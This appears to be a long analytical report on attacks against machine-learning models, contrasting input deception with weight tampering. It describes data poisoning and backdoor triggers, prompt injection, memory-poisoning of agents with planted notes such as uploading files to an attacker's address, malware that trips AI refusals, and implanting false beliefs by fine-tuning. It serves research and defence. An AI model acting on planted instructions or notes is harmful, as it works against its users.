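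When an attacker's prompt slows a model for other users, comparing the model with a clean copy could point to the wrong cause. The attacker's prompt would take about as long on the clean copy, which correctly points to the input. But an investigator might start with a complaint from an ordinary user whose request was slow because it had to wait in a queue. An idle clean copy would answer that request quickly, so the investigator might suspect tampering. Counting tokens instead of seconds avoids this mistake, because both copies use a normal number of tokens on the ordinary request.

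The attack harms the service around the model. It does not damage the model in the strict sense, because the model still answers ordinary questions as well as before.

Yet the attack depends on what the model has learned. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that text placed in a robot's surroundings reliably slows down the robot's model only if the text suggests that careful reasoning is necessary. The strongest versions combined a numerical scenario, an ethical conflict, an instruction to reason and a formatting rule. Like an adversarial example, such text exploits a learned response, but it causes a delay, which may be as dangerous as a wrong answer if the robot is moving.

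Attackers can also plant a backdoor that makes a model reason excessively when its input contains a trigger. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists two such attacks, BadReasoner and BadThink. A clean copy of the model should reason at a more normal length on the same input.

Some inputs make a model stop instead of slowing it down. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026), hackers put a comment about a forbidden subject in a malicious program so that an AI tool would refuse to analyse the rest. A clean copy of the tool would probably refuse too. The refusal fits both columns of the table because the tool's owner loses the analysis and the attacker gets what they wanted.

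### Poisoning as deception of the learner

Training turns data into weights. If A is the training procedure and D is the training data, the weights are w = A(D), and the deployed model computes f(x; A(D)) for an input x.

An attacker who poisons the training data leaves the training algorithm unchanged and gives it a crafted input, which has the same form as deception. The attack is also tampering with the deployed model, because it changes the model's weights without permission. Whether poisoning damages or deceives "the AI" therefore depends on whether "the AI" means the deployed model or the training algorithm. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, the attacker misleads the training algorithm with real spam, and this damages the filter.

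Souly and colleagues (2025) showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a trigger that made a language model produce gibberish. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A Bulgarian news article, Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, notes that a few hundred documents could compromise both small and large models.

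This attack misleads the developer, who mistakes the poisoned documents for ordinary text, but not the person who later enters the trigger, since gibberish is obviously wrong. The output is as useless as a badly damaged model's, but only when the trigger is present. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning under integrity, not availability, although an attacker could use a gibberish trigger to deny people a service.

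A copy saved before the model trained on the poisoned documents should not respond to the trigger in this way, but the developer may not have one. Retraining a large model without those documents is very expensive.

An attacker can also run the training. Dir.bg reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, retrained a freely available model in less than an hour for under $100. Ten malicious examples were enough to make it write code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own software on the victim's machine. Paxton-Fear chose the data and ran the training herself, so she used training to tamper with the model and did not deceive any developer.

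If an attacker published a model like this, it would mislead the people who downloaded it and trusted its code. If the attacker instead slipped the ten examples into another developer's training data, that developer would be deceived too. The published model is easier to investigate because investigators can use the original model as the clean copy.

### Blinding and spoofing sensors

A self-driving car's model receives only measurements from the car's cameras and other sensors. Many of these cars carry a lidar, which fires laser pulses and times their echoes. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds after the pulse comes from an object about 15 metres away.

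In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin and colleagues (2017) attacked a commercial lidar in two ways. They blinded it with light strong enough to saturate the sensor, so it could not detect anything in that direction. They also spoofed it with false echoes, which made points appear where there was no object. These points could seem closer to the lidar than the spoofing device was, so an attacker could create a false obstacle between the device and the car.

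Blinding resembles damage because it removes information about whatever is there, while spoofing resembles deception because it supplies false information that the attacker chooses. Neither attack changes the model's weights. An attacker can blind a camera with a bright light or spoof it with a projected image of a road sign.

When an attacker spoofs a lidar, the false information enters at the sensor, and the model may interpret it correctly. If the measurements show an obstacle 15 metres ahead and the model reports one, a person who examined the same measurements would probably agree. By contrast, a person looking at an adversarial photograph of a stop sign would still see a stop sign, even if the model did not.

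Blinding can also mislead the car's software, depending on how the software is designed to handle missing echoes. If it treats them as an empty road, the car may drive towards an object that the lidar cannot detect, and crash. The car can instead slow down, stop or rely on its cameras if the software treats a sudden loss of echoes as a fault.

A clean copy of the model would make the same decision from the recorded measurements in either case, which points away from tampering. But the investigator cannot use this comparison to tell a false echo from a real object, because the sensor has already turned both into measurements. They need independent evidence, such as a camera recording of the same stretch of road. They should also test the sensor. A laser strong enough to burn part of a camera's chip would spoil every later picture, even though the model's weights still matched the clean copy.

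## Whether changing the input and changing the weights are the same thing

Corrupted weights and a sign with stickers on it can make a car's model return the same wrong label, which suggests an argument against the whole distinction:

1. For any error that a change to the input causes, some change to the weights causes the same error.
2. Attacks with the same outputs are the same attack.
3. Therefore, damaging a model and deceiving it are one kind of attack under two descriptions.

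The first premise is true for most models and has a short proof. The second is much weaker.

### Copying an input change into the weights

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, and each row of the table produces one weighted sum. If an attacker adds d to the input, the layer computes W(x + d), which equals Wx + Wd. To get the same result from the unaltered input, the attacker has to add a change D to the weights such that

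(W + D)x = W(x + d)

The Wx terms cancel, which leaves Dx = Wd. One solution is

D = (Wd)xᵀ / |x|²

Here Wd is a column of numbers, xᵀ is the input written as a row, and |x|² is the sum of the squared features. The product of the column and the row is a table of the same shape as W. Multiplying the solution by x confirms that it works, since xᵀx equals |x|² and the two cancel, leaving Wd.

The formula fails if every feature is zero, because every weighted sum is then zero whatever the weights are. Otherwise, the proof extends to deep networks that begin with a linear layer, as *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) points out. The altered first layer passes on the same numbers that x + d would have produced, so the later layers compute the same output. Many image classifiers start with a layer that reuses a few weights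 across the picture, so D may not be possible there, but an attacker can apply the formula to a later layer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) applies it near the end of a language model to convert noise in the model's internal values into an equivalent change to its weights.

Many other weight changes satisfy Dx = Wd. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that this one is the smallest, measured by the sum of the squared changes. Its side effects are also limited. It shifts the output for another input z by (Wd)(xᵀz) / |x|², which is zero when z is at right angles to x.

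### How narrow a weight change can be

In the 100-feature classifier, W is a single row of weights, each +0.1 or −0.1. The crafted change d lowers the score of the chosen input by 0.6, from 0.4 to −0.2. Every feature is +1 or −1, so |x|² is 100 and the formula gives

D = −0.6 xᵀ / 100 = −0.006 xᵀ

Each weight therefore moves by 0.006 against the sign of its feature. The chosen input now scores −0.2 although nobody has altered it.

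The effect on any other input depends on how closely it resembles the chosen one. An unrelated input matches it in about half its features, give or take a few, so xᵀz is typically about 10 in size and the score moves by about 0.06. This fine adjustment changed about 3% of other labels in the previous section. An input that differs from the chosen one in just five features has an xᵀz of 90, and its score falls by 0.54. If the classifier read road signs, the next photograph of the same sign would probably also be affected.

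Other weight changes lower the chosen score by the same amount but do more harm elsewhere. Subtracting 0.6 from every score, for instance, changes about 23% of labels.

Larger networks also allow narrow changes. *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that makes an image classifier mislabel one particular photograph without altering the photograph. The attack changes only last-layer weights belonging to two classes, the right one and the one the attacker wants. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, it succeeded every time with an average of 7.37 bit flips, and accuracy on other images fell by 0.09%. The attacker must know the whole model and be able to flip any bit precisely, which real memory chips seldom allow.

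*The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021) describes even narrower changes. The attacker alters a single unit so that it responds to one trigger image. In one set of experiments, this unit's output was zero for every image in a separate validation set, so no test on those images could have revealed the change. The unaltered network often gave the trigger image its ordinary label, and in those cases the error came from the altered weights rather than the image.

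A weight change can therefore be as narrow as an input change.

### The same output from different attacks

The proof matches the two attacks on one input. The table compares them on the 100-feature classifier in other respects.

| | d added to the input | D added to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the attacked input | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Score when another user submits the original input | 0.4 | −0.2 |
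| Typical shift for an unrelated input | 0 | 0.06 |
| Score when a clean copy processes the input that caused the error | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The two attacks match only in the first row. An attacker who adds d must control that input and add d again to repeat the error. Adding D requires write access to the weights, but the error then occurs whenever anyone submits the input, until somebody restores the weights. The second premise is therefore false and the conclusion does not follow, because two attacks with the same output on one input can differ in who can carry them out, who suffers and what repairs the harm.

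A defender of the argument could require the outputs to agree on every input, not just one. Suppose an attacker sticks a transparent film on a camera's lens, and the film adds the same pattern d to every picture. In a linear classifier, this lowers every score by 0.6. A second attacker could get the same result by changing the model to subtract 0.6 from every score. The outputs would then agree on everything the camera records, and both effects would last. But the first attacker needs access to the lens, while the second needs access to the computer's memory, and removing the film would undo only the first attack.

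The film does show that the distinction depends on what counts as part of the model. If software adds d to each picture just before the model receives it, an owner who counts that software as part of the model will call this tampering, while one who counts only the weights will call it a change to the input. Either definition works, as long as the owner states it before investigating.

*Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (2023) argues that for any change to a set of training data, some change to the weights produces the same training loss, which is the average error on that set. This is a weak form of agreement, because two models with the same average error can make their mistakes on different people.

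The proof also shows only that a weight change can reproduce the effect of an input change, not the reverse. Suppose damage has raised the first weight of the classifier from 0.1 to 1000, so that an input scores −999.5 instead of 0.4. To get that score from the undamaged classifier, an attacker would have to move every feature by about 100, when ordinary features are +1 or −1. The attacker would also need a different change for each input, because the damage lowers some scores and raises others. In a layer with more outputs than inputs, some weight changes have effects that no input change can reproduce.

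Training a model to resist one kind of change does not reliably protect it against the other, which suggests that the two are not interchangeable in practice. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that models trained to resist crafted inputs were as vulnerable to weight changes as ordinary models, and sometimes more so. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that training against small weight changes slightly improved resistance to crafted inputs, but training against large ones reduced it, perhaps because the network had too little capacity for both.

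These results are compatible with the proof that each input change has a matching weight change. An attacker who can write to the weights can also make many changes that match no small input change. Researchers therefore need separate measures for input changes and weight changes. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026), for example, calculates the smallest weight change that can break a prediction, as a counterpart to established results about inputs.

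### Context as a change to the weights

The same question takes a different form for language models, because an attacker usually adds text to the input instead of shifting existing numbers. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines information from the current token with information from earlier ones, and a small feed-forward network processes the result.

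Dherin and colleagues compare a block's calculation with and without some piece of context, such as a set of worked examples in the prompt. Let a be the attention layer's output for the current token without the context, and a + d its output with the context. If W is the first table of weights in the feed-forward network, the formula from the proof gives

D = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

A block with weights W + D and no context then produces the same output as the original block with the context. D is called a rank-1 change because it is a column times a row.

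The simplest version of the theorem leaves out the connections that carry a block's input past its layers. Including them requires also changing constants that the block adds to its output. Dherin and colleagues checked the full version on a ten-layer transformer that had learned to fit straight-line relationships, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the basic result to every position in the text and to blocks with the usual normalisation steps. Goldwaser and colleagues covered the designs of current models such as Gemma and Llama, which lack the added constants. They tested a one-billion-parameter Gemma model by removing the prompt and recalculating the weights before each new token. In 32-bit arithmetic, the modified model chose the same tokens as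 the original model with the prompt. In a less precise 16-bit format, the tokens matched 87.5% of the time, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100%.

The theorem implies that a prompt injection hidden in an email affects an assistant's next token exactly as a certain weight change would. Prompt injection might therefore seem to be a way of tampering with the model.

Changing the input is not the same as changing the weights, for three reasons. First, the stored weights never change. Dherin and colleagues call the weight change "implicit" because the computer does not calculate it. The assistant's next user, whose documents contain no such sentence, gets the original model.

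Second, D depends on a, which differs from token to token. The exact change for one token is generally wrong for the next, so no single altered model corresponds to the email. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the changes for many tokens into one lasting change. The altered model added and multiplied numbers as well without the instruction as the original did with it. But accuracy at naming a country's capital fell from 79.0% to 47.6%, and results on newly added facts got much worse when the question's wording differed from that used to calculate the change.

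Third, the theorem applies to all context, harmless or not. A user who asks for a summary in French also "changes the weights" in this sense. If that counted as tampering, so would every ordinary request, and the word would no longer distinguish attacks from normal use.

Goldwaser and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show that a transformer learns from its prompt by running a training procedure. It does suggest that an attacker could turn an effective prompt into a lasting change to the weights. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) lists several methods for writing the effect of a context into the weights, and cites a related one that installs a backdoor. To use any of them on a deployed model, an attacker needs write access to its weights, authorized or not, and a person sending an email does not have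 that access.

### Searched damage and what the model learned

An attacker who searches for the most damaging changes to a model's weights seems to exploit what the model has learned just as much as one who crafts an input. Rakin and colleagues ruined an image classifier by flipping 13 bits, which they chose with a search that follows the gradient, and the gradient depends on the trained weights. People often describe only deception as exploiting what a model has learned, and describe damage as destroying it.

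The 100-feature classifier shows how similar the two searches are. Its score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight, so the score's gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights is the list of features. The gradient-sign method moves the input against the signs of the weights, while the narrow weight change moves the weights against the signs of the features.

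Because of this symmetry, the two changes require different information. The attacker needs to know the sign of every weight, which training determined, to craft the input, but can make the narrow weight change knowing only the input and how far its score must fall. The usual description is therefore partly right for this classifier, because the crafted input relies more heavily on what the model learned. This argument doesn't carry over to deep networks, where the gradient for an early weight depends on all the layers after it.

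Earlier examples also show that the description fits only some attacks of each kind. Crafted inputs can fool a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled a trained network through blind spots that carried no useful information about real images. Among the damaging attacks, Abumandour and colleagues broke models without knowing the values of their weights, but Bai and colleagues' attack depends closely on learned features. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged and alters only how the last layer turns their outputs into a label.

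Whether an attack "exploits what was learned" therefore cannot distinguish deception from damage. The phrase describes how an attacker finds an attack, and an attacker can study a model closely to break it. To demolish a bridge with a few small charges, an engineer also has to know how it carries its load.

A better test is which function produced the error. When an attacker deceives a model, the function the model learned produces the error, so an unaltered copy given the same input makes the same error. A gradient search uses the learned function to choose which bits to flip, but after the flips a different function computes the answers. This test correctly classifies the random network and Nakkiran's examples, because the unaltered weights produce the error in both cases, whether or not they contain anything useful.

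The older description still helps predict whether a crafted input will work on other models, because inputs that exploit patterns useful for a task transfer more often than inputs that exploit flaws specific to one model.

### Notes planted in an agent's memory

In the table above, the change to the weights lasted and the change to the input did not. In agents with stored memory, a change to the input can also last. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as those for reading email or editing files. Many agents save notes about a user's preferences and past tasks, and the software adds relevant notes to the model's input in later sessions. A note therefore persists between sessions, as the weights do, but reaches the model as text.

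Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied attackers who use a document to plant a false note. The attacker cannot see or change the weights, the memory or the later conversation. One example of such a note is that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. The attack has three stages:

1. The user gives the assistant the document, and the assistant saves the note.
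2. In a later session, the software retrieves the note because it seems relevant.
3. The model acts on it, although the document is no longer there.

The first stage succeeded in up to 99.8% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi K2.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harder to attack and saved only 15 of the 200 notes meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate program managed the memory, the whole attack changed the assistant's conversation as intended in 41% to 74% of tests, depending on the model. The paper's most prominent figure, 60–89%, is hard to use because it is the share of retrieved notes that led to the attacker's action in the abstract, but the share of notes retrieved in the introduction.

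Some earlier attacks assumed that the attacker had more access. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, required direct access to the agent's memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes Zombie Agents, in which the attacker only has to put instructions on a web page that an agent visits.

A prompt injection has to be in the model's input each time it takes effect, whereas a planted note has to be written successfully only once. Dash and colleagues explain that current agents keep no reliable record of where a note came from, so text from a stranger's web page later looks like the agent's own knowledge. Their attacks on two agents succeeded about half the time on average. Defences against prompt injection gave only partial protection, because a planted note may be an ordinary-looking false statement that contains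 no instruction to detect.

How long a note influences an agent depends on the agent's memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems that used the same language model. They added one malicious passage to the result of a single tool call, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. After they tuned the passage to each system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9% to 46% of later tasks.

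In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work, the effect weakened over time in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions, probably because Letta keeps some notes permanently in the model's input. But when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's agent never carried out the attacker's aim in a later task, and the rate in the other four systems was between about 1.5% and 5%. A note can lose its effect when the system retrieves other notes instead, whereas the effect of a flipped bit in a weight does not fade as the model is used.

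However, a planted note can spread. An agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the same instruction. Yang and colleagues found this in all five systems. With the tuned passages in a system called A-MEM, 63% of the sessions that retrieved any malicious content retrieved at least one of these copies. Some agents also turn completed tasks into reusable procedures. Dash and colleagues warn that such a procedure can include a step the attacker added, and that the agent may treat each error-free run as evidence that the procedure works.

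A planted note is a lasting, unauthorised change to the agent, so it is reasonable to say that the attacker has tampered with the agent's memory. But the model's weights are unchanged, and a clean copy given the same request and note should behave the same way. The attacker deceives the model twice, first into saving the note and then into acting on it. Poisoned training data also turns a passing input into something stored, but it does so by changing the weights.

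If an investigator runs only the user's latest request on a clean copy of the model, without the notes the software retrieved from memory, the error will probably disappear, and they may wrongly suspect someone of altering the weights. They need to include every retrieved note, then repeat the test without the suspicious ones. Reloading the model would not help the user. Somebody has to delete the planted note and any copies the agent has made of it.

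## Whether a model can be deceived at all

Researchers often write that an attacker "fools" or "deceives" a model. A critic could object that this is only a figure of speech:

1. To deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally.
2. Machine-learning models have no beliefs.
3. Therefore nobody can deceive a model, and an attacker can only make it malfunction.

If a model cannot be deceived, stickers on a stop sign and a flipped bit in a car's memory are both just ways to make a machine go wrong. Whether it can be deceived depends on the definition of deception and on the kind of model.

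### Definitions of deception

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) discusses seven definitions. Under the traditional one, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The victim can be anything capable of having beliefs, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants, so the fact that a model is a machine does not by itself settle whether it can be deceived.

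Lying is narrower than deception. On the traditional definition, a liar must address someone they take to be a person, so nobody can lie to a robot. But people can lie to other people through a machine, for example by typing false answers into a bank's cash machine. Similarly, someone who shows an identity-checking service a picture of somebody else may deceive the agency that relies on the service, even if the model has no beliefs.

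Another definition adds that the victim must base the belief on evidence that the deceiver has produced. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that claims to prove that vampires exist and the book convinces Ben, but not if he causes the belief by operating on Ben's brain or drugging him. Philosophers were drawing this distinction by the 1970s, and it is very close to the one between tampering with a model and crafting its input.

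Some definitions also count keeping someone from a true belief as deception. Critics reply that a person who never learns something is ignorant rather than mistaken. By the same reasoning, an attacker who blinds a self-driving car's lidar does not deceive the car, but one who feeds the lidar false signals might.

### Deception without belief

Biologists say many animals deceive others, although neither animal is likely to have complex beliefs or intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes of females of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. If deception requires beliefs, biologists are using the word metaphorically in such cases.

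Skyrms, a philosopher, gave an influential account of such cases in 2010. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reconstruct it as three conditions: the signal carries misinformation, it systematically benefits the sender, and it systematically harms the receiver. The amount of information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that is not actual. A road-sign model's label can do this. Suppose that one in ten signs on a car's route is a stop sign, but among the signs that the model labels "speed limit", only one in 80 is. If the model labels a real stop sign "speed limit", the label lowers the probability of the actual state from 1/10 to 1/80, so it carries log₂ (1/80 ÷ 1/10) = −3 bits about that state.

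The condition about harm is harder to apply, because a road-sign model has no welfare to lose. Its owner or a passenger is harmed instead. Artiga and Paternotte argue that deception requires neither harm nor benefit. White lies, for example, can help the listener. After a fight with another male, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo called Yeroen limped only when that male was nearby. This looks like deception whether or not the other male was harmed.

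They replace the costs and benefits with a condition about function, by which they mean the reason why something exists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On their definition, something is deceptive if

- it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping a particular piece of information from the target; and
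- it succeeds in causing a misinformative state.

The function can come from natural selection or from somebody's intention. If an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign to make a model misread it, the stickers meet both conditions. Mud that splashes onto the sign might cause the same wrong label, but it has no such function, so the model has made an error without being deceived. The definition therefore separates crafted inputs from accidental ones, which the clean-copy comparison cannot do.

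The functional account does less well at separating deception from damage. The bit flips that made a language model name William Henry Harrison as the first US president also had the function of causing a misinformative state, and they succeeded. In a footnote, Artiga and Paternotte mention parasites that alter the nervous systems of small crustaceans so that they swim near the surface, where predators are more likely to eat them. Both authors accept that a full theory may have to exclude such cases, along with false representations inserted directly into a brain. The account would then need something like the rule about evidence that separates Andrew's book from Andrew's operation.

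The definition may also be too broad. Someone who holds a lit match under a thermostat to turn off the heating meets both conditions, but few people would say they had deceived the thermostat. A defender of the definition can accept this result, since the claim is only that the match and the firefly's flash work in a similar way. A later article, *Deception as Mimicry*, answers some objections to the functional theory by treating deception as a form of mimicry. An adversarial example is an odd mimic, because a stop sign with stickers may look nothing like a speed-limit sign to a person and resemble one only in its effect on the model.

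Step 1 is one of several definitions of deception, and under the functional definitions an attacker can deceive a model that has no beliefs. This is a weak sense of the word, and anyone who uses a stronger one has to show that the model has beliefs.

### The case for and against belief in language models

Part of the case that a model cannot be deceived concerns language. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes the view that chatbots cannot assert anything because they have neither beliefs nor intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, a model's output "Harrison was the first president" is poor evidence that the model believes anything about Harrison. But their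 argument is about outputs, and a model might still have internal states that work like beliefs.

Other doubts come from experiments. Language models may make contradictory choices when a question's wording changes, act against their stated beliefs, or give probabilities that break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list these findings but point out that people do all of this too. The failures could show that a model has no beliefs, or only that it reports them badly.

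Whether a model can be deceived depends largely on what a belief is. On a dispositional theory, to believe something is to be disposed to act and think in certain ways. An interpretationist attributes beliefs to a system if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. A representationalist looks for internal states that represent the world. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories of all three kinds and finds that almost all of them allow language agents to have beliefs. A theory that also requires dispositions to conscious experience would be much harder for a model to satisfy.

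Smolin and Wilder based an experiment on the interpretationist idea. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. They asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

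They then checked whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. In their main analysis, the chance of answering "yes" to a decision question j depends on z in a simple way:

logit Pr(yes) = aⱼ + bⱼ · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and aⱼ and bⱼ are constants fitted to each question. The formula has to be simple because a flexible enough one could represent any behaviour with a single number. The researchers estimated z from the answers to one kind of question and used it to predict the answers to the other kind.

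For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve accuracy. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of capable models in settings like these. They make no claim about whether interpretationism is true. Decisions about a single yes-or-no fact are also a small part of what language models do.

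*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that an internal state representing a belief should be accurate and coherent, work the same way across subjects, and play a part in what the model does. Accuracy or coherence alone is not enough, because many internal patterns could have either property by accident. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, found that larger models pass consistency checks on their answers more often, though it acknowledges that whether to attribute beliefs to models is still disputed.

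Step 2 is therefore too sweeping for capable language models. They have states that guide many different answers in a fairly consistent way, and that is enough for belief on several respectable theories. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can still reject this conclusion, and none of these experiments gives them a reason to change their mind.

### Why an image classifier is different

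An image classifier only labels pictures. Saying that it "believes" a sign is a stop sign predicts only that it will output "stop sign", which anyone can already see from the output. The classifier makes no other decisions to predict, so the description adds nothing. The 100-feature classifier from the earlier sections would pass a crude version of the test perfectly, because its score alone determines its only answer.

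A whole car is more plausibly deceived than its classifier, because the car's software may use the classifier's label to brake, plan a route and warn the driver. If these actions are consistent with one another, one might say that the car, rather than the classifier, believed the sign was a speed-limit sign. The classifier would then be more like the car's eye.

An attacker can therefore deceive an image classifier only in the functional sense, but may be able to cause something in a capable language model that is close enough to a false belief to satisfy the traditional definition.

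Many attacks on language models do not need a false belief. When an email tells an assistant to forward every message about passwords, the assistant may obey without accepting any false statement, unless it takes the instruction to be the user's. A planted note saying that a user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address is a clearer case of deception, because the note is false and the attack works because the model later treats it as true.

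### Implanting a false fact

If a model can hold a false belief, somebody might also create one by changing its weights. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a famous golfer turned down a rival tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

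- Prompting. They used Claude, another language model, to write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each fact and kept the most effective.
- Mechanistic editing. A program called AlphaEdit changed the weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

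A model that repeats a sentence may not believe it, so the researchers tested how deep each change went. They first gave the models tasks that depended on the fact but did not ask about it directly. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that figure when it writes code for a smart oven and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance costs. Models changed by prompting or fine-tuning usually passed these tests, though less reliably with the absurd facts. Mechanistic editing often changed one consequence of the fact but not others.

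When the researchers told each model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, the prompted model often went back to the true answer, while the fine-tuned model mostly kept the false one. The fine-tuned model also kept defending the false fact through four rounds of debate with another language model, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. In a similar experiment on Qwen3-32B, more time to reason made little difference.

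Models learned absurd claims less robustly. One model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage that stated it. So it is hard to say what such a model believes about gravity.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's internal values with probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe classified most of the facts implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true. A stricter probe, which searched a smaller model for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge, detected most of the falsehoods. Among the facts implanted by fine-tuning, it missed every one about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that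 a detectable difference may not mean the model disbelieves the implanted fact. Their invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

The usual vocabulary fits these results poorly. Prompting is the method that resembles deception in this report's sense, because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it produced a shallower belief than fine-tuning, which changes them. The bit flips that made a model name Harrison were more like mechanistic editing, and may have changed an answer without changing anything that should be called a belief.

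Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the two approaches. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a labelled slot before its document. They then put new false facts in the slot. The original model acted on such a fact, without mentioning that it came from the prompt, in 9% of answers to simple questions, while the model trained on 10,000 facts did so in 86%. But when a user pushed back, the trained model gave up the fact more readily than models fine-tuned on that one fact. An attacker with access to the weights could presumably use similar training to make a model easier to deceive later.

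Sutradhar and Roger also asked each model whether various things were real or fictional. Of these, 24 were real and 24 were either famous from fiction or newly invented. The models fine-tuned on a single fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, although their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. The training had therefore damaged the models as well as implanting a belief.

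### Deception or surgery

Whether an implanted fact counts as deception depends on how it was implanted. AlphaEdit calculates which weights to change and changes them, which is much like Andrew operating on Ben's brain. Fine-tuning on invented documents is more like Andrew's book, because somebody fabricates evidence and the model acquires the belief the same way it acquired its other knowledge.

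The change in the weights does not count against this. Ben's brain also changes when he reads the book, since people cannot form lasting beliefs without some physical change. The definition depends on whether the change came about through evidence.

Training responds to some of the things that make evidence good or bad. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training documents disagree, models may adopt the more frequent claim or the one from the more trustworthy-looking source. In their own experiments, varied documents instilled facts better than paraphrases of one text did, and training instilled plausible facts more firmly than absurd ones. Plausibility would not matter if training could write any belief directly into a model.

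A model trained on false text is only partly like a person reading a false book. The reader can put the book down, check its references or ask a friend, whereas training adjusts the model's weights to predict whatever text it receives. The person running the training can also repeat a false claim thousands of times. This is closer to schooling a child entirely from false textbooks than to misleading an adult, though most people would still call it deception.

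Fine-tuning a model on false documents can be both deception and tampering, as poisoning is. It is tampering if the owner has not authorised it, but not if the owner runs it for research, as Slocum and colleagues did.

### How criminal law dealt with machines

Long before adversarial examples, lawyers had to consider whether a machine could be deceived, because people put false coins and stolen cards into machines. Several older English offences applied only if the defendant had obtained something by deception. Courts and commentators generally took this to mean deceiving a human mind, so a person who dealt only with a machine might escape the charge.

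Under section 2(5) of the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The offence no longer requires anyone to believe the representation, so it can apply without treating machines as having beliefs. It is enough that the defendant makes the representation dishonestly, knows that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intends a gain or loss of money or other property. This description fits someone who sends a false photograph to an automated identity check to claim benefits. It probably does not fit someone who puts stickers on a stop sign, since they may want no money and have submitted nothing to the car.

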